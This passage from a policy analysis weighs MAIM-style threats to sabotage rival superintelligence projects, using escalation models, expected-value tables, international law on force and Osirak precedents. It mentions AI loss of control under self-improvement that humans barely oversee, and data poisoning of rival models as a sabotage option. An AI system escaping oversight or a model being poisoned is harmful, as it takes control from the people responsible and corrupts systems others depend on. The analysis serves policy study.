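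Fearon's argument may not reassure the leaders who have to decide. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. Governments might also respond to better missile defenses by hiding nuclear weapons at sea or inside a rival's territory, and some of these measures would be dangerous even if they restored the balance.

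### Does the danger come from the threat or from the race?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr gave the most direct warning about escalation in March 2025. They argued that because nobody would know when a rival's AI had become dangerous, each government would watch the other with near paranoia. The result, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." An early critic of Yudkowsky's essay also thought that giving in to one ultimatum could make war more likely later.

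Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these objections apply to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM, because rivals would have poor information and reasons to attack even if nobody had proposed the framework. They think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models. Sabotage gives such a country a less drastic option. They also expect the escalation ladders, talks and inspections they propose to make an attack less likely to spread. They think a secret race between heavily protected projects would be more dangerous.

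Hendrycks and Khoja are right that critics should compare MAIM with a race, not with peace. But threats of sabotage could make an already dangerous race more dangerous. Announcing a threat could change whether a state races, whether its rival attacks, and whether the attack leads to war. The invented numbers below are based on the assumptions that a ladder makes an attack easier to interpret, and that a government that has announced a threat is more likely to carry it out, to avoid looking weak.

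| | No announced threat | Threat discourages racing | Threat hardly discourages racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state races | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that its rival attacks if it does | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the attack leads to war | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Overall chance of war | 3.6% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

With these numbers, the announcement lowers the risk of war only if it cuts the chance of racing from 60 percent to below 40 percent. Whether MAIM would prevent war therefore depends heavily on whether it would deter racing, which is doubtful if a state is determined. If a state raced anyway and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja think others could justifiably consider "sober next steps." But a government that had tried every milder step and was sure of its rival's hostility would be closer to war.

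Inspections are more likely than an announcement to reduce the risk of war. They could reassure a government that its rival was not racing, keep it from attacking the wrong building, and give both sides a process to follow before anyone used force. Brundage distinguishes a threat to punish violations of well-defined safety standards from a preemptive strike, which becomes more likely when no such standards exist. His distinction favors an agreement like MIRI's over a threat that each government defines for itself.

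Public discussion could also make an attack easier to imagine. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), study what would make states more or less likely to launch a preventive war over AGI. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to transform the balance of power, so Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become may give leaders a reason to attack, but keeping quiet will leave them unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably reply that leaders will notice anyway, and it seems unlikely that governments would overlook the technology for long. Even so, a government that had spent years explaining why it might bomb a data center would find it easier to do so.

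The Soviet Union made a threat of this kind in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites, and similar hints reached other governments. Partly because of the threat, China agreed that fall to the border talks Moscow wanted. But Chinese leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing in October and put their armed forces, including nuclear units, on alert. This brought the two countries closer to a nuclear war that neither wanted.

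MAIM might also prolong the most dangerous period. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND and Perry World House volume that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments can only guess at what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. If Kreps is right, a standoff that held AI just short of the red line for years would be dangerous unless very good inspections reduced the uncertainty.

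### What game theory and simulations add

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to study a race for superintelligence, which their subtitle calls "self-defeating." According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that the race would raise the risk of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, and would be more dangerous to international stability than the nuclear race.

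In a related argument, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each side does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. In the paper's example of such a game, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is better for each country whatever the other does.

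They object that racing harms the winner too. One of the five catastrophic risks they list is a preventive war by a country that expects its rival to use AGI to dominate it, especially if the rival cannot convincingly promise not to. Suppose, to extend their example, that any race, even by one country, lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 points to account for the expected harm from war or loss of control. A country that races alone then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. But if its rival is racing, it gets 0 by joining in and -2 by staying out. Each country would therefore hold back if it trusted the other to hold back, and race if it did not.

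Threats of sabotage could help in that situation by making racing alone less attractive. They could also destroy the trust that both countries need if each saw the other's preparations for sabotage as part of a plan to win. *Against racing to AGI* allows for "carefully crafted deterrence measures" alongside cooperation, and describes both as preferable to a race.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a gloomier result. It models the United States and China as players who would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other, whereas in MAIM the expectation of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage rare. The competition becomes fiercer and less stable when the model includes "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes.

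These results depend on the payoffs the researchers choose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, and subtracting 2 points was enough to change the order. The models are therefore better at showing which beliefs lead to conflict than at estimating how likely conflict is. Another RAND report uses a mathematical model in this more limited way, so that policymakers can compare strategies under different assumptions about the benefits of being first and the risks, including war.

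Simulations with human players can reveal reactions that a formula omits. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers acted out an AGI race set in 2026. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power.

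The exercise partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because the crisis grew out of the race and an export ban before anyone bombed a data center. But it was a single session, the moderator decided how much the ban had raised the risk, and the players faced no real consequences. Real leaders might be more cautious or face pressures at home that no exercise could reproduce.

### When an attack would be worth the risk

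A government that wanted to decide rationally would compare the harm an attack was likely to prevent with the harm it was likely to cause. It should attack only if:

(reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe) × (harm of the catastrophe) > (increase in the chance of war) × (harm of the war)

Both sides of this inequality refer to changes in risk. If the project has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and an attack would lower that to 45 percent, only the 15-point reduction counts in favor of attacking. If the race already carries a 5 percent chance of war and an attack would raise it to 25 percent, the 20-point increase counts against attacking. This accounts for Hendrycks and Khoja's point that some of the danger exists even without an attack.

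The two officials in the table below disagree only about how dangerous the project is. Both think an airstrike would remove a quarter of the danger and raise the chance of war by 20 percentage points. They expect an AI catastrophe to kill all 8 billion people and a war to kill 2 billion.

| | Official who fears AI more | Official who fears AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without an airstrike | 60% | 8% |
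| Chance after an airstrike | 45% | 6% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 1.2 billion | 160 million |
| Expected deaths from the added risk of war | 400 million | 400 million |
| Is the airstrike worth the risk? | Yes | No |

The two would agree only if their estimates of the original chance of catastrophe were both above or both below 20 percent. This is why Yudkowsky could accept some risk of nuclear war that most of his critics would not, even if they value human life equally and agree about how China would respond.

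A covert cyberattack needs less justification but also accomplishes less. If it raised the chance of war by 2 percentage points and removed only a twentieth of the danger from AI, it would be worthwhile to anyone who put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. The less worried official would still oppose it, though only narrowly. Someone who expected the attack to delay the project by only a few weeks should oppose it even if they thought catastrophe was much more likely.

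Today's estimates of the danger may also be the wrong ones to use, because governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war could also take the other measures that the early critic of Yudkowsky's essay listed. If safety research and a cutoff of chips would lower the first official's estimate from 60 to 15 percent, an airstrike would no longer be worth the risk. An attack has to be better than every other option, including the Rideout and restraint strategies, not just better than doing nothing.

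Fearon identifies another way the calculation can go wrong. If people may attribute to AGI any power that the laws of physics allow, including mind control, the possible harm has no limit. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. A country would have to destroy the work in its own laboratories too, since nobody could be trusted with such power. He therefore thinks policymakers should ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do, such as predict the outcome of a war or guarantee that a first strike would succeed. A government that fears domination should also lower its estimate of its losses if it could still deter an invasion.

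The value of the future is also at stake, not only lives. Delaney compares a future in which sabotage threats lead to nuclear war, one in which they produce a negotiated slowdown, and one in which the United States races without interference. He would judge the last two by multiplying the chance that researchers learn to make superintelligence safe by the value of the future that follows. China would share power after a negotiated slowdown, while the United States would dominate if it raced without interference.

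Suppose an American values a safe future under American dominance at 100 and a safe future shared with China at 80. If researchers have a 30 percent chance of success in a race and a 60 percent chance after a slowdown, the race is worth 30 and the slowdown 48. If a future after nuclear war is worth 10, the threats are better than the race as long as their chance of causing that war is below about 47 percent. But if the chances of success are 80 percent in a race and 90 percent after a slowdown, the race is worth 80 and the slowdown only 72. The American would then oppose the threats even if they carried no risk of war.

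## Is the threat legitimate, and whom would it bind?

An airstrike could be illegal even if it prevented more harm than it caused. International law does not let a state bomb another whenever it expects a net benefit, partly because a government that wants a war can usually produce an estimate that supports one.

### What the law says about force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, forbids members to use force against another state or to threaten it. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions:

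- The state where the force takes place consents to it.
- The UN Security Council authorizes it.
- A state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack, and uses only as much force as it needs.

The ban on threats matters here because deterrence depends on making threats. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) concluded that if using force would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. A country may say that it will defend itself if attacked, because that use of force could be lawful. An explicit warning that the United States would bomb a particular Chinese data center would probably break the rule, unless the bombing would be legal. A vague remark about keeping all options open might not, since the court said that whether a signal counts as a threat depends on the circumstances.

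Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, but a government that adopted their framework would still need the sabotage to be lawful.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait for the attack to begin. Those who think it need not wait usually cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when a British force crossed the Niagara River and burned an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." In 2004, a panel of experts advising the UN secretary-general accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence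 to the Security Council. The United States has sometimes favored a looser standard, and its 2002 National Security Strategy argued that the idea of imminence had to adapt to terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction.

Training a model is not an attack, and a government that fears what the model may do next year has plenty of time to deliberate. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defense. They were considering AI research in general, and a project on the verge of superintelligence would be a closer case. Even then, someone would normally have to use the system to build weapons and decide to attack with them.

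The law of self-defense fits loss of control even less well, because an accident is not an armed attack. A state might instead plead necessity, which can excuse breaking an international obligation if the state does so to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In 1967, British planes bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the crew had left the ship, and the wreck was not on anyone's territory. Under the usual statement of the rule, necessity does not excuse aggression against another state.

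A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it might also cite the most famous part of the 1996 opinion, in which the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its "very survival" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. But they were discussing extreme cases of self-defense, and did not suggest that a state could attack first because it feared for its survival.

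Some legal scholars think international law needs to change. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, objects that it leaves the development of disruptive military technology largely to defense contractors and military planners, and he proposes a legal framework for the period long before any fighting starts. Grimal and Pollard (2023) would loosen the rules of self-defense to allow some force against grave threats that are not yet imminent, partly because AI could help a defending state judge whether force was its last resort. Applied here, that would mean a state using its own AI to help decide whether to attack another country's AI project. Grimal and Pollard call their position "highly provocative," which suggests how far it is from current law.

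The Security Council can authorize force against a threat to peace without waiting for an attack, which makes it the clearest legal route to a strike on a data center. But the United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, can each veto its decisions. The Council could in principle authorize an attack on a rogue cluster in a small country, but not on one in the United States or China.

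### The precedent of Osirak

Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor is the closest test of how governments apply these rules. Israel claimed self-defense, arguing that Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from any more such acts "or threats thereof." The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government considered the attack a violation because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reasoning left some room for a strike after diplomacy had failed, but the other Council members had not endorsed it.

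The Council also recognized the "inalienable sovereign right" of all states, especially developing countries, to pursue technological and nuclear development for peaceful purposes. A government whose data center had been bombed would certainly quote that line. But Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had testified that its safeguards were working. No inspectors could vouch for an AI project in the same way today. Under a treaty like MIRI's, a country that had let inspectors in would have much stronger grounds for complaint than one that had kept them out.

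When the UN Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, it said Iraq was entitled to compensation but imposed no sanctions. It passed no resolution at all when Israel bombed the suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. A government considering an attack on a data center might therefore expect to get away with breaking the law, at least if it or an ally had a veto. But Iraq had to rely on the Council because it could do little to Israel on its own, while China or the United States would have other ways to respond to an attack.

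Many people also distinguish between what is legal and what is right. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without Security Council approval, to stop Serbian forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo, an independent international commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate." Supporters of a strike on an AI project who hoped for the same verdict would have a harder case to make, because the world could see people fleeing their homes in Kosovo, whereas the harm from a superintelligence would still be a forecast at the time of the strike.

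### When a data center becomes a military target

Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack. It applies equally to the aggressor and the victim, so a strike can comply with it and still be part of an illegal war.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how this law would apply to Iran's strikes in March 2026. A data center counts as civilian unless it contributes effectively to military action, now or in the future, and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A building where an army runs its targeting software meets both conditions. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough by itself, because the particular building has to serve the military. Attackers who are in doubt must assume the building is civilian and may not bomb it to find out, although Iranian state television gave roughly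 that explanation for the strikes.

Many of the AI projects that rivals might fear would not meet this standard while their models were still in training. A rival may suspect that the finished model will design weapons, but it would need to be almost certain of a future military use, and a speculative advantage does not count. Nor could it bomb a data center just because the military now uses a model that was trained there. If a company used a data center to train a commercial model during the week and to run intelligence software for the army on Sundays, the building could be a lawful target in wartime, but only because of the army work.

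A legal expert told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, the whole building can then become a target. Lawyers disagree about how to treat the civilian servers inside. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel would not count damage to those servers as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would require an attacker to weigh it against the military advantage. Under the Red Cross's view, the attacker would also have to use a cyberattack instead of a missile if both would gain the same advantage. Under either view, an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths elsewhere, for example in a hospital that loses a critical service, but not inconvenience such as trouble with mobile banking.

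The people who work on AI have stronger protection than the buildings. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), examines whether staff at a data center with military customers could lose their civilian status by taking a direct part in hostilities. A researcher at a private company in peacetime is plainly not doing that. The assassinations on Delaney's list of possible Chinese tactics would therefore be very hard to justify under any of these rules.

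### Why cyber sabotage is easier to defend

States have long sabotaged one another in peacetime. In 1916, German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbor, months before the United States entered the First World War. Corn and Jensen say that no rule of international law makes cyber sabotage illegal in itself, so its legality depends on what the attacker does and why.

They focus on data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. They think it would be unlikely to count as a use of force because it breaks no equipment and injures nobody. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, did count, though no state has formally said so. A cyberattack that burned out a data center's transformers would be more like Stuxnet than data poisoning.

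Milder sabotage may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think this depends on the attacker's aim. The United States might be coercing China if it corrupted Chinese data to dictate China's choices, but it might break no rule if it quietly made a Chinese model worse.

Announcing a red line would weaken the attacker's legal defense, because it would be good evidence that the attacker meant to dictate its rival's choices. But MAIM depends on such announcements, because a red line that rivals don't know about can't deter them.

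The United States could not easily describe the sabotage as a response to Chinese wrongdoing. International law lets a state take some otherwise illegal countermeasures against a country that has wronged it, but Corn and Jensen find that AI research does not usually wrong another country. They say they are examining whether the law would rule out sabotage, not advocating it.

### Who is the aggressor?

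Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor, and the threat of sabotage as an attempt to preserve a balance of power. They consider the threat proportionate because a state with superintelligence might be able to escape nuclear deterrence.

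This argument exposes a weakness in the ordinary rule, which requires a state to wait until an attack is imminent. The rule assumes that the state will still be able to defend itself at that point, which would be false if a rival's superintelligence had already taken away that ability.

But gaining power is different from using it. In 1945, the United States acquired a weapon that no rival could match. Stalin had good reason to be afraid, but few people would say that this entitled the Soviet Union to bomb Los Alamos. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that they expect superintelligence to give its owner complete control over everyone else, which the early atomic bomb did not. Their claim of self-defense therefore depends on that prediction, which Fearon and others dispute.

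The danger of losing control is a better argument for the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an intelligence recursion would endanger even the developer's allies, because humans would barely oversee it. This argument doesn't require proof that the developer has hostile intentions. A country that tested an experimental reactor upwind of its neighbors would owe them some say in the test, however friendly it was. The danger justifies strong demands for information and safeguards. Whether it justifies an attack depends on how likely a disaster is and whether the developer has refused all milder measures.

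Under MAIM, each government also judges for itself whether a rival's project is a bid for dominance. Because it competes with that rival, it benefits if the project fails, even if the accusation is false. A court would not let someone with such an interest both judge the accusation and act on it by force.

The definition could also cast the United States as the aggressor, which many American readers would not expect. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies plan to pursue a recursion, and quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Most of these companies are American. A Chinese official who accepted the argument could conclude that the United States was the likeliest aggressor and that sabotaging American data centers would be self-defense. That conclusion is consistent with the framework, which is meant to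 make the threat mutual, but an American official could not accept it while using the argument only against China.

Most governments now treat AI training as lawful commerce. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people consider training normal and legitimate, but consider missile strikes on data centers "beyond the pale." They think MAIM would require governments to start regarding the largest training runs or data centers as acts of war. Delaney adds that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international politics, so attitudes toward physical strikes would have to change most.

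Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right that attitudes will change, but a government cannot fairly punish a rival today for breaking a norm that it hopes will exist later. Punishment would be even harder to justify if the government encouraged the same conduct at home, as the White House does by pushing for faster construction of data centers. The United States would have a much stronger case against a Chinese recursion if it had already banned recursion in its own laboratories.

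### Countries that never agreed

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent. A country can therefore refuse to join a halt on AI, just as India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three built nuclear weapons, and nobody bombed their facilities to enforce the treaty.

Yudkowsky conceded in his 2023 clarification on Twitter that most international agreements "bind only their signatories." He thought that threatening to strike a country that hadn't signed would be "extraordinary," but that a halt requiring every country's consent would be "impossible." A coalition of nuclear-armed countries could decide to enforce the halt even if Russia, for example, stayed out.

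He cited Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, arguing that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The example doesn't help him much, because the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while Israel did not.

His moral argument is stronger. We usually let countries refuse treaties because they bear many of the consequences themselves. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a country that built one would kill billions of people who had never agreed to the risk, and its objection that it never consented to the treaty would seem minor. If he is wrong, the coalition would have bombed a country for refusing to sign the treaty.

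MIRI tried to give this position a legal basis. In *Article XII*, its draft treaty invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defense against superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. The coalition could also argue that a member of the treaty had consented to the use of force by joining, although lawyers might dispute whether the member could withdraw that consent before an attack. The clause adds no legal basis for attacking a non-member, because members cannot enlarge their right of self-defense by agreement among themselves, and under Article 103 of the Charter their obligations to the UN override any conflicting treaty.

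Scher and colleagues rely more on politics, expecting that world leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited force against a rogue project. Britain's campaign against the slave trade offers some support for this. In 1817, a British court ruled that the navy had no right to seize a French slave ship in peacetime without France's permission, however wicked the trade. Britain spent the following decades negotiating treaties that let it search other countries' ships. In 1850, it lost patience with Brazil and sent warships into Brazilian ports to seize slavers there. Few people today would take the slavers' side, but the harm done by the slave trade was already evident, whereas the case for attacking a rogue superintelligence project depends on a forecast.

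The Security Council could lawfully bind countries that refuse to sign. In 2004, it ordered every state to keep terrorists and other private groups from getting weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the state had joined the relevant treaties. It could impose a limit on AI training in the same way. If the United States and China were already leading a halt, as MIRI proposes, they would presumably vote for the limit. The coalition would then need to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to veto it, which would be much easier than persuading every country to join.

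### Whether the enforcers accept the same limits

The proposals differ most in whether the states that threaten force would have to obey the rule themselves.

| | Who must hold back? | Who decides that someone has crossed the line? | Do the enforcers have to hold back too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's call and MIRI's drafts | Every state, including those that don't join | Members, with a council to review their actions | Yes |
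| The 2025 framework | Any state that might bid for dominance | Each rival for itself | Only if someone else can threaten them |
| The middle-power coalition | Every state, including the superpowers | Members together, under published red lines | Yes |
| Stokes's planning proposal | China | The United States | No |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other signatories gave up the right to build them. India refused to sign partly because it considered this discriminatory. MIRI's draft is fairer in this respect. The agreement, as MIRI summarized it in 2026, would give the United States and China special powers over enforcement, but they would break it if they used those powers to keep superintelligence for themselves.

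Stopping only China is the hardest option to defend to anyone outside the United States. An American supporter might argue that a democracy is more likely to use AGI responsibly. That is a reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but it won't persuade a Chinese government that expects American AGI to be used against it, and it doesn't address the danger that American developers might lose control of their AGI.

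### Allies, middle powers and companies

Some countries could come under attack because of AI projects they don't control. As UNIDIR notes, a country may use data centers located elsewhere, so a belligerent might strike far beyond the original conflict, even in a neutral state. If an American laboratory trained part of its model in Norway, China might have a reason to attack Norway, and NATO's other members would have to decide whether to treat that as an attack on them all.

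Allies might also want to restrain the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about loss of control would entitle Britain or France to object to an American recursion, and perhaps to threaten to disable it. But both rely on the United States for intelligence and defense, so they would struggle to make the threat convincing.

A country without powerful cyber forces or long-range missiles has even less influence. MAIM is mutual only among states that can damage one another's projects. If Indonesia started a project that alarmed Washington, American hackers could disable it, and Indonesia could do little in return. Indonesians would also face the consequences if Washington or Beijing lost control of an AI, yet they would have no veto over either project. A middle-power coalition is attractive mainly because its members would try to use their numbers and trade to gain leverage that none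 of them has alone.

A government is harder to blame for an AI project when a private company runs it. Delaney points out that many independent companies make the key decisions about AI in the United States, though he expects the government to get more involved if China starts attacking them. International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as an act of its government unless the government directs or controls it. If an American company began recursive self-improvement to increase its profits, it would be hard to argue that the United States had committed aggression.

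The United States would still have some responsibility to prevent the laboratory from harming other countries. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible after fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged farmland in Washington State. They ordered Canada to pay compensation and set rules for how the smelter could operate. A similar approach to AI would begin by demanding that the government regulate the company. The dispute would become one between states only if the government refused.

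A president who wanted to satisfy a Chinese demand might have no clear power under existing law to stop a company from training a model, and Congress might be slow to change the law. China might mistake the delay for defiance. Governments that expect to make or receive such demands would therefore need laws that let them halt a project quickly.

The companies would be exposed to attacks that they could do little to prevent. UNIDIR says that they build their data centers to withstand hackers and natural disasters, not military strikes. The legal expert who spoke to The Intercept warned that a military's decision to share commercial cloud facilities with civilian services could raise legal concerns if it made a strike more likely or more harmful to civilians. A company could reduce the danger to its other customers by keeping military work in separate buildings.

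### Would deterrence freeze the balance of power?

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would favor the states that are already powerful. Wildeford and Delaney count locking in the current balance of power as a cost to the United States, but people elsewhere could object for different reasons. A standoff that protected China from American domination would also protect the Communist Party from domestic opponents who hope for outside help, and a country like India might resent a rule that prevented it from catching up through its own breakthrough.

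Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat to preserve a balance, and nobody can be sure which state would win a race. The American in the earlier example valued a safe future under American dominance at 100 and one shared with China at 80. If the same person valued Chinese dominance at zero, they would prefer a race to a shared future only if the United States had a better than 80 percent chance of winning, even before counting the risk of war or of losing control of the AI.

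The freeze might also be less complete than critics fear. Nuclear deterrence made it extremely dangerous for great powers to conquer one another, but their relative wealth still changed. China's share of the world economy rose from about 4 percent in 2000 to about 17 percent in the early 2020s.

How much room MAIM left for such shifts would depend on where governments drew the line. If they drew it at fully automated research, most of the economy could develop normally. But a declining power might be tempted to call its rival's ordinary progress destabilizing and use the threat of sabotage to protect its own industries. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie sabotage to concrete national security interests, but each government would decide what those were, and one that was losing its markets might define them broadly.
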